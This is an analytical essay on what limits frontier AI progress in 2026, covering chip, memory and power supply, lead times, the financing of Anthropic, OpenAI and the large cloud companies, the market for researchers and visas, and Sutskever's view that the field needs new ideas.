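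The most likely outcome is a slowdown around the end of the decade. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and software progress stayed at threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three-quarters of the present speed. The slowdown would be larger if having fewer chips for experiments also slowed the search for better methods.

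### Do longer lead times slow the build-out?

Second and Ho (2025), in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, predicted an earlier slowdown for a different reason. Since nobody knows what a vastly larger model would earn, investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once. They are more likely to fund perhaps a tenfold increase, see what the resulting products bring in, and then decide about the next one. Larger steps take longer because they depend on slower kinds of construction. The essay, which Epoch AI published, gives these estimates:

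| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

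Every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had compute worth over $15 billion at the time, and Second and Ho thought the stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but growing delays would push it back to about 2035. They still expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years, because developers would devote a larger share of their chips to training.

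The leading developers did not slow down in 2026. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to November figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Colossus 2 had grown from the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s at the end of 2025 to 1.5 million. Second and Ho used Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana as an example of a long lead time and expected it in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

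One reason for the miss is that the two biggest buyers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all their compute and rarely wait for their own data centers to be built. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX, a direct competitor. These buyers spend sums from the lower rows of the table with a lead time closer to that of the top row. This works only as long as someone else owns chips and is willing to rent them out, so it depends on the same slack as the growth in training compute.

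The argument has held up better for the industry as a whole. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's latest figure for yearly growth is 2.6-fold, a modest slowdown if the two figures measure the same thing. The dates for new TSMC and SK Hynix plants confirm the long delays that Second and Ho expected for chip plants. The year 2026 is too early to test the largest steps, because most of what opened that year was already under way when they wrote.

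### Which link is tightest?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said memory chips were the current limit, but that it would probably be something else tomorrow (Albergotti, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, 2026). CNAS concluded in May that power had been the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 and that chip production had since replaced it. The data-centre executives in New Delhi said the reverse five months later, but they were describing the things they buy themselves. A firm that builds data centres hires electricians and applies for grid connections, while its tenant often has to find the chips.

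The rent for an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and an H100 cost more to rent than it had several years before, although computing hardware normally gets cheaper with age. These prices show that chips in operation are scarce, but they don't show the cause, because a shortage of electricity would raise the rent just as a shortage of memory would.

The price of memory is more informative. If developers had more chips than they could plug in, they would have little reason to pay extra for more memory. Some memory prices rose by over 600 percent in 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 SK Hynix's operating profit was about 80 percent of its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 percent in two years. Some of this could be due to hoarding, as it was in the pandemic, but large customers have reportedly offered to pay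 for new production lines at SK Hynix, and few would do that just to order more than they needed.

Wafers are probably scarcer than TSMC's list prices suggest. The company is considering price increases of only 5 to 10 percent for 2027, but it reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even when others would pay more, and customers who want more than their allocation may have to pay up to 25 percent extra. The list price is therefore probably well below what some customers would pay for additional wafers.

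Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. An H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out, while a year's electricity for a 1,000-watt chip costs just under $900 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even at three times the normal electricity price, a developer would spend far more on the chip. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to work around the limits of the grid. They install gas turbines on site, and Google has bought an energy developer that builds solar plants and storage alongside data centres in Texas. Microsoft has signed a long-term contract that supports the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island. Other firms are converting former cryptocurrency mines, which already have large grid connections.

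These efforts are good evidence that power is scarce in many places. They also suggest that enough money can deliver some of it a year or two sooner, at least until turbines run short as well. Workarounds for chips take longer. TSMC has hired another manufacturer to make part of its packaging, with volume production starting in 2028, and is discussing using a chip plant that Musk plans to build.

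The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to bring new hardware into use in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which is evidence against a general shortage of powered buildings at that time. When TSMC judged in October that chips were short, it had already taken the supply of power into account, and it has sent a team to the United States to check on electricity and building sites. Memory was probably the tightest constraint worldwide in late 2026, with advanced wafers close behind, while power was the limit for particular companies and regions. If memory prices fell while rents for running chips stayed high, that would be good evidence that buildings and power had become the main limit. Investors are already nervous about this, and SK Hynix's shares had lost just over half their value since the middle of the year, partly because of delays in building data centres.

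### Rationing, and what it means for research

AI companies have also rationed their own services. In 2026, Anthropic cut how much subscribers could use at peak hours. OpenAI's finance chief said the company was passing up opportunities for lack of computing power, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*. OpenAI also dropped its video-generation model. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the company supply-constrained.

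Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is uncertain because it counts tokens from small and large models alike. Capacity for agents, which work through long tasks, has since grown faster than estimated. It rose 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

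Rationing is weaker evidence about frontier progress than it looks. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so heavy users have little reason to hold back, and a company would need limits even in a milder shortage. A developer can also restrict its customers to keep chips for research. OpenAI appears to have done the opposite, since research took a smaller share of its compute in 2025 than in 2024. But its total compute quadrupled. Even if research had used all of it in 2024, half of the 2025 total would have been twice as much.

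## Could the money run out?

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion from customers. Over the same three months, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which own many of the data centres that AI developers rent, spent about $210 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived assets (capital expenditure). Some of that spending was unrelated to AI, and the four companies also sell their own AI services, but customers' payments probably cover only part of the cost of AI computing power. The rest comes from the profits of older businesses, from lenders and from shareholders, and lenders and shareholders could decide to stop funding it.

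### Who pays

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the four companies' own spending forecasts. The last column of the table shows free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital expenditure. Those figures come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting.

| Company | 2026 capital expenditure, forecast in January | Forecast in October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
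|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |

The October forecasts add up to $720–740 billion. That total overstates spending on AI, since only about $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter went to its cloud division.

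Until recently, advertising, software and online shopping earned enough to pay for the data centres. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies had $62 billion of free cash flow between them, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Meta (2026) reported an operating margin of 20 percent for the third quarter, half the figure a year earlier.

Borrowing fills part of the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Companies are also selling shares. Meta launched a sale of about $35 billion and plans another of up to $60 billion, as Portfolio's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026) reports, and Alphabet has planned to sell securities worth $85 billion. Meta is also using other investors' money to build data centres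 in Louisiana and Texas. It is paying 20 percent of the $41 billion cost and will rent the centres once they open.

Bank of America estimates that capital expenditure by the large cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027 and leave them about $163 billion short of cash. That shortfall is large, but five companies borrowed more than that in nine months of 2026.

### The finances of Anthropic and OpenAI

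Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The company mainly blamed compute that it had rented at short notice, and also cited $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was another non-cash charge. Anthropic had issued notes that holders can convert into shares, and it recorded the charge because the notes rose in value as the company did.

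Anthropic has committed to pay about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months, and about half of the total before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November, its stock-market listing and a private share sale raised more than $107 billion, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. Together these come to about $250 billion, enough for more than three years of payments at the coming year's rate but only a little over half of what falls due by late 2030, so revenue has to cover the rest.

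OpenAI is in a weaker position. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The adjusted figure looks better than the full one because it leaves out employees' stock pay. In the second quarter, including that pay raised OpenAI's loss from $10.1 billion to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*. Anthropic had an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion in the third quarter, which is a fairer comparison than its $567 million loss. The gap in sales is not exact, because Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. At the third-quarter rate, OpenAI would lose about $44 billion a year, and investors would have to cover that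 loss before it could expand at all.

### How models pay for their successors

Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute, which helps to make better models. Todd describes this loop in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* As an example of why customers pay, he says an AI agent can do an hour's programming for about 30 cents, while a person would cost about $30. He calculates that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026.

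Anthropic's accounts show its revenue growing faster than its spending on compute. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier, while the bill for compute and infrastructure was about 5 times as large, at $9.9 billion. Revenue per dollar of that bill rose from roughly 67 cents to about $1.70. When revenue didn't cover the bill, growth made the company more dependent on investors. By the third quarter of 2026, customers were paying for the compute and for most of the staff and other costs, though nothing was left over to pay for expansion.

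The weak point is having to guess demand in advance. Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). In 2026 it guessed too low and had to rent $5 billion of extra capacity in one quarter at a much higher price. Guessing too high would be more dangerous, because many of the contracts cannot be cancelled, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026), and the company would owe the money even if customers didn't come.

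Better models may also fail to raise revenue if competition forces AI companies to cut prices. OpenAI has cut its prices to win business customers. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, though revenue still rose by more than $5 billion. Some customers had already begun to resist the cost by June, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), and they can switch to cheaper open models.

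### If training costs keep rising

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. Training compute grows faster, at fivefold a year, because a dollar buys more performance each year. Four years of 3.5-fold growth would multiply the cost by about 150.

Developers don't publish what their current training runs cost, so any figure is an estimate. Anthropic spent $1.5 billion on servers for training in 2024, according to reporting by The Information quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*. If that spending grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach about $18 billion in 2026. An estimate from the company's accounts is similar. Anthropic's bill for all its compute was running at about $40 billion a year in the third quarter, and if half of that went to research, as at OpenAI in 2025, the figure would be $20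 billion.

The table starts from $20 billion. The 2028 revenue target comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

| Year | One developer's training cost | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $20 billion | Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026: $33 billion |
| 2027 | $70 billion | all the payments Anthropic has contracted to make within twelve months: $70 billion |
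| 2028 | $245 billion | Anthropic's revenue target for 2028: $190–200 billion |
| 2029 | $860 billion | 2026 capital expenditure of the four cloud companies: $720–740 billion |
| 2030 | $3 trillion | annual output of the United States: a little over $30 trillion |

The $20 billion covers experiments as well as the final run. The final run alone might cost a tenth as much, but at this rate of growth its cost would reach each figure less than two years later.

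Revenue would have to grow by about 37 percent a quarter to keep up with costs that rise 3.5-fold a year. Both companies exceeded that rate in the third quarter, Anthropic at 47 percent and OpenAI at nearly 50, but Anthropic's growth was down from 144 percent the quarter before. Its target for 2028 implies much slower growth, with revenue a little less than doubling each year from 2026. If revenue only meets that target, training would cost more than all of it in 2028. The target may well be too cautious, since at 47 percent growth a quarter Anthropic would take in about $200 billion over the next four quarters. If it isn't, growth in training budgets has to slow by about 2028 unless outsiders cover the difference. By 2030 even very generous outsiders would struggle to do so, because a single developer would need a sum equal to a tenth of American economic output.

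### Is money scarcer than hardware?

For now, some buyers have money they can't spend. Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and extra money would not have brought its data centres into use any sooner. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes its finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying "We still have demand that exceeds supply". Anthropic wrote in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". People who think capital is abundant can point to such cases.

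Prices support this view in Anthropic's case. The company sold about 5.8 percent of its equity in the listing and raised $81 billion, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). In 2024, when it was worth around $20 billion, the same stake would have raised little more than $1 billion. Investors wanted more shares than they got. BlackRock asked for roughly $10 billion of shares and received about half, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. So Anthropic could raise capital cheaply in the same autumn that it paid a steep premium for compute.

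Hock Tan of Broadcom, which supplies AI developers, named capital as his company's biggest constraint in October. Anthropic's largest commitment is about $161 billion for equipment leases linked to Broadcom. A lease lets the user pay over several years, so someone else has to fund the equipment at the start. In the same deal, a developer can therefore feel short of chips while its supplier feels short of capital.

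Capital also became harder to raise during the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after its results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, and the Nasdaq index lost more than 11 percent between early October and Anthropic's listing. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.2–1.3 trillion in November. The listing still succeeded, valuing the company at about $1.4 trillion. Borrowing may be harder. The investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to rate Anthropic just below investment grade, which would raise its interest rates.

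### Supplier financing and the risk of a bust

Several of the investors also sell to the companies they invest in. Nvidia, Google and AMD were among the buyers of $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in the private sale, and Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have shown interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors.

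Critics use the term "circular financing" for deals in which a chipmaker invests in a developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The extra sales push up the chipmaker's share price, which makes its next investment easier. This is fine if customers outside the circle eventually pay enough for AI, and a chipmaker may know a developer's prospects better than a bank does. But while the investments continue, they make demand look stronger than it is. If customers then pay less than expected, the chipmaker loses both its sales and the value of its stake.

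The shares are the smaller part of the problem for Anthropic, since $26 billion is only about 3 percent of its commitments. The bigger risk is that the contracts depend on one another. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments of its own at the end of September, and it is relying on customers such as Anthropic for some of the revenue to meet them. Anthropic in turn relies on its five largest customers for about a quarter of its revenue. SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June, plans to spend $278 billion on its data centres in 2027 and has commitments of up to $120.5 billion from Anthropic. A sharp fall in one company's revenue forecast would therefore affect several companies' balance sheets at once.

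A bust would slow frontier progress but not stop it. The chips already in data centres would keep running, and renting them would probably cost less. If spending on training held steady, better chips would still raise training compute by about 1.5-fold a year. With software progress at threefold a year, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over half the present speed. This assumes developers could still afford the experiments that software progress depends on. OpenAI would be more exposed than Alphabet, which has other profitable businesses, so a bust might affect which company leads more than it affects the pace of progress.

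### Did financial strain lie behind the calls for a slowdown?

In September 2026, amid public calls to moderate frontier development, Hsiao (2026) suggested in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race* that a coordinated slowdown could ease some of the financial pressure on developers. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A developer that cuts its training budget alone falls behind, but a coordinated cut avoids this. Anthropic also has more demand than it can serve, so it could earn revenue almost immediately from chips it took out of training. However, a slowdown would not release Anthropic from its contracts.

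Hsiao adds that public evidence does not establish cost pressure as the motive. People who benefit from a proposal may still support it for other reasons, and someone who sincerely feared the technology would have made the same appeal. Internal documents could settle the question. Evidence that the companies losing the most money pushed hardest for a slowdown while cutting their own orders could partly settle it. Anthropic's commitments to Google instead rose from $114.5 billion to about $121 billion between its first filing and the amended one. At the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training for the sake of safety and not to bend to business pressure, but he would have said this whether his motive was safety or cost.

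## Are there too few skilled people?

Some of the money raised for AI goes to individual researchers, in amounts that companies used to pay only to acquire other companies. In July 2025 Meta reportedly offered Ruoming Pang, who ran the Apple team that builds its general-purpose models, more than $200 million over several years, according to the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다* (2026). Judging by price, people like Pang are extremely scarce, but most workers counted as "AI talent" are in a quite different labour market.

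The recruiter Aaron Sines thinks 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can build and deploy a large general-purpose model. The researchers who decide what a frontier developer tries next must be fewer, probably a few hundred, though nobody has a proper count. They know which data a team threw out, which experiments failed and what to change in the next model. Papers and code leave most of this out, so people learn it mainly by working on large training runs. The number of experienced researchers therefore depends partly on how many of these runs the industry could afford a few years earlier.

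Engineers who write the software and keep the chips running are a much larger group, and so are the specialists who adapt finished models for banks or hospitals. The consulting firm Bain expects American demand for AI workers of all kinds to pass 1.3 million in 2027, with fewer than 645,000 people to meet it. This gap is hard to interpret because demand depends on pay. Pay for AI skills has risen 11 percent a year since 2019, which is fast, but employers who could fill only half their posts would probably raise it much faster. A shortage of specialists also slows adoption more than it slows progress at the frontier, where its main effect is to reduce the revenue that pays for research.

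### What researchers said in 2022

The usual evidence that people matter more than chips is a survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *The Main Resource is the Human* (Musser and colleagues, 2023) reports the survey, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gives the full method. The team collected addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry. In 2022, 410 of them completed the questionnaire and 123 answered part of it, together under 2 percent of the list. Two-thirds of those who completed it worked at universities.

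The team asked each person about the project that had contributed most to progress in their field. About 90 percent said specialised knowledge or skill was very or extremely important to its success, and 52 percent said the same of large amounts of compute. This is weak evidence that skilled people are scarcer than compute, since hardly any research succeeds without skill, and an input can be essential without being scarce. The team later asked what respondents would buy first if the budget of their current project doubled, which is closer to asking what limits their work. About half would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth would buy compute. Respondents had also turned down or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected one because compute was short.

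Part of the explanation may be that 82 percent of the academics used on-site machines that somebody had already paid for, so extra compute can look free to them in a way that hiring another researcher never does.

Respondents would mostly have hired people for their own projects, but as a group they gave compute more credit than researchers for the whole field's progress. They generally agreed that both had contributed over the previous decade, but 59 percent strongly agreed that compute had driven progress, against 32 percent for growth in the number of researchers. For the next decade, 53 percent expected better algorithms to drive progress, 40 percent more compute and 35 percent more researchers.

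The heaviest users of compute worried most about getting enough of it. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was already limiting progress on large general-purpose models, but say that this affected a small minority of researchers. In an opinion piece for The Hill, Musser (2023) argued that policy should serve the AI field as a whole and not "a few important but anomalous language models". That is reasonable advice for a government that funds all kinds of research, but frontier models are the anomalous ones, and the survey contains little evidence about what limits them. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have asked researchers the same questions since.

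### Meta's hiring

In June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg began personally contacting researchers to staff a new laboratory at Meta. He argued that research on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, needs the smallest group that can keep the whole system in mind. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, whose co-founder Alexandr Wang moved to Meta to run the laboratory. Within the month, eight OpenAI researchers had reportedly agreed to join, including the three who had set up its Zurich office. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told his staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something.

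The sums are disputed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million. People at Meta called this exaggerated, and Lucas Beyer, one of the Zurich three, said he had received no such bonus. Dünya's *Zuckerberg’in peşinden koştuğu yapay zekâ yıldızı Meta’dan ayrılıyor* put an offer to the engineer Andrew Tulloch at over $1 billion, while *Звезду ИИ-отрасли не удержал рекордный контракт на $1,5 млрд* (2026) put it at $1.5 billion over six years. Meta said the published figures were wrong.

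Even the largest of these figures, $1.5 billion over six years, could be rational. It comes to $250 million a year. Anthropic probably spends around $20 billion a year on compute for research, so a researcher whose choices made that compute just 1 percent more productive would be worth $200 million a year. At a laboratory with a hundredth of the compute, the same person would be worth $2 million a year. The high pay shows that top researchers are scarce, but it is this high largely because they direct so many chips.

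It is hard to say whether Meta got what it paid for. In September 2026, a little over 14 months after the laboratory's official start, the company launched an assistant called Muse alongside a new family of models. Tulloch then left after about 11 months at Meta, reportedly for Anthropic. Meta was still hiring, and Luke Metz had joined in August after working at OpenAI, then at the start-up Thinking Machines, then at OpenAI again (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

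OpenAI still had the highest-scoring model on the Epoch Capabilities Index that September, despite losing those researchers. Every leading developer's models improved over those months, so crediting Meta's hiring with an improvement would require showing that its models improved faster than the frontier. Even then, part of the gain would be due to chips rather than the new staff, because Meta was also spending heavily on data centres.

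The losses probably hurt Apple more. Its core model team had only 50 to 60 people, and about a dozen leading researchers and engineers left its AI organisation in 2025 for Meta, OpenAI and other companies. But these moves didn't change the number of researchers in the field as a whole. They spread know-how between companies, which may speed up progress a little, but they also took up some working time.

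### Do researchers follow the chips?

People who think compute is the real limit reply that top researchers change employers largely to get more of it, so a company that can't attract talent is really short of chips. This is plausible, since someone with an idea about very large models can't test it at a company that can't afford to train one.

There is little evidence that researchers move to get more compute. In Georgetown's CSET survey, most academics did not name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry, though the survey covered academics in general, not the few whom frontier developers compete for. The moves of 2025 and 2026 don't fit the theory very well either. Researchers left OpenAI for Meta, which probably didn't have the most compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI that year, and it had no trouble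 growing.

A company's total computing power can be misleading, because researchers care about their own share. A new laboratory with a few dozen members could offer each of them more chips than a bigger company with thousands of staff. No company publishes its computing power per researcher, so this can't be tested properly.

Researchers also have other reasons to move. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than their holders would have to pay to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That averages over $18 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September, though outsiders don't know how unevenly the options are spread. Anthropic also says it looks for people who share its mission. Researchers probably consider only developers with a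 great deal of compute, then choose among them based on pay, colleagues and purpose.

### Staff numbers and chips

Frontier developers could hardly have grown as they did if they had been unable to find people. In 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information.

| Company | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Later figures | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
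| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 940 at the end of 2024, 5,300 in September 2026 | about 3 times a year |
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | about 4,500 in March 2026 | about 2.2 times a year |

OpenAI planned to reach about 8,000 staff by the end of 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026). Older and larger organisations grow more slowly. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts Google DeepMind at about 6,700 people, growing 1.4 times a year. The same post finds slower growth at OpenAI, 1.7 times a year, when it uses Epoch AI's staff counts. Companies do not all count their staff in the same way, according to Epoch AI's *AI companies*.

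Spending on compute has grown faster still. Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, or about $1.4 million for each employee it had at year-end. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at an annual rate of about $7.5 million per employee.

Most of the new staff are not researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted vacancies in March for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* and found that research made up 12 percent of those at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent. A company short of researchers would presumably advertise for more of them, although one advertisement can lead to ten hires and companies don't recruit star researchers like Tulloch through advertisements. Ordinary programming looks even less likely to be the limit now that Claude writes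 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people could remain a bottleneck where AI lacks "taste", roughly the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

Budgets offer another way to compare people with chips. Let R be research output, L labour at wage w, and E experimental compute at price r. If a company can buy as much of both as it likes at those prices, gets twice the output from twice of everything, and spends its budget as well as it can, then

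wL / (wL + rE) = (∂R/∂L) × (L/R)

The equation sets labour's share of the research budget equal to the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1 percent. If staff took a quarter of the budget and compute the rest, 10 percent more staff would add about 2.5 percent to output, and 10 percent more compute would add about 7.5 percent.

The White House's *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) put labour at 29 to 49 percent of frontier developers' total costs. Compute has since become the larger cost. At Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, it costs more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. These shares are a rough guide because they cover whole companies, not just research. The formula also assumes that developers can buy as many chips as they want at the market price.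 When suppliers ration chips, an extra chip is worth more than it costs, and compute matters more than its share of the budget implies.

Whether a developer short of chips could make up for it by hiring depends on how easily researchers can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity of substitution from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they count raw compute, the elasticity is 2.58, which means that extra researchers could replace a good deal of it. Their other estimate instead counts the near-frontier experiments that a company can afford, which become more expensive as frontier models grow. That elasticity is about zero, which means that extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments. Neither result is secure, because there are only 27 yearly observations. The model also assumes that all staff are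 equally good, which is strange when one person can cost $200 million.

On this evidence, a shortage of leading researchers affects which company is ahead more than how fast AI advances overall. Developers have multiplied their staff year after year, but for most of 2026 they could not get the chips they wanted at normal prices.

### Visas and students

American developers depend heavily on people from abroad. Foreign students earned nearly 60 percent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded over the past decade, according to the policy centre NSPC Batten (2026). Anthropic's prospectus lists changes to immigration policy among the risks to its business (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*).

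In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on certain new petitions for the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, which mostly affected people still outside the country. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, and an appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Trump extended the measure to September 2027, but a judge in California also blocked it (National Law Review, *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*). By October officials had begun to approve petitions without the payment (Hindustan Times, *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee*). The government has appealed and has proposed a separate fee of $103,265.

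No study seems to have isolated the effect of the $100,000 payment. Mint's *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee hits legal hurdle* reports that new H-1B approvals for Indian citizens fell to about 57,000 "last year", 28 percent below fiscal 2024. If "last year" means fiscal 2025, the payment can have caused almost none of the fall, because that year ended eleven days after Trump signed the proclamation. Many of these visas go to Indian technology-services firms, which send engineers to work for clients and do not build frontier models.

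Frontier developers could easily afford the payment. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the past year. Limits on the number of foreign workers are harder to get around. The Labor Department has suspended Microsoft and seven other companies from a step in getting permanent residence for their foreign staff, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection*. An affected company can still employ people elsewhere, as OpenAI did in Zurich, so tighter American rules may move some of the research abroad instead of preventing it.

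Enrolment in US computer science programmes is falling, too. If this is because new graduates can't find entry-level coding jobs, the industry doesn't lack beginners. In any case, someone who chose another degree in 2026 would not have graduated until around 2030, or finished a doctorate until some years later. A fall in the number of graduate students would matter sooner, because developers recruit many of their junior researchers from this group.

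## Is the field short of new ideas or of new data?

Developers pay leading researchers so much because they expect good ideas from them. Some well-known researchers think ideas are now the scarcest input, and that the industry has relied on chips to make up for the shortage. Others worry more about data, since developers have already trained their models on much of the text online.

### Sutskever's age of research

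Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had raised $3 billion by late 2025 and had no product. In an interview that November with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), he said that AI was in an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, when people tried many things to see what worked. An age of scaling followed, because developers had found that a larger model with more compute and more text reliably did better. Scaling was a low-risk way to spend money, so they all did it, and the result, in his words, was "more companies than ideas". He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, so he thought the field had to go back to research.

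Sutskever's main evidence is that models are much worse than people at applying what they learn on one task to others. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A classmate who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He suspects that developers make the problem worse by inventing training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on.

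Sutskever also thinks that good ideas can be tested with fairly little computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, needed two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64. But these ideas succeeded, and nobody knows how many others failed because their inventors lacked the computing power for a proper test. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after developers had tried it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed.

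Three days after the interview appeared, Sutskever softened his claim. He wrote that existing methods would keep delivering improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

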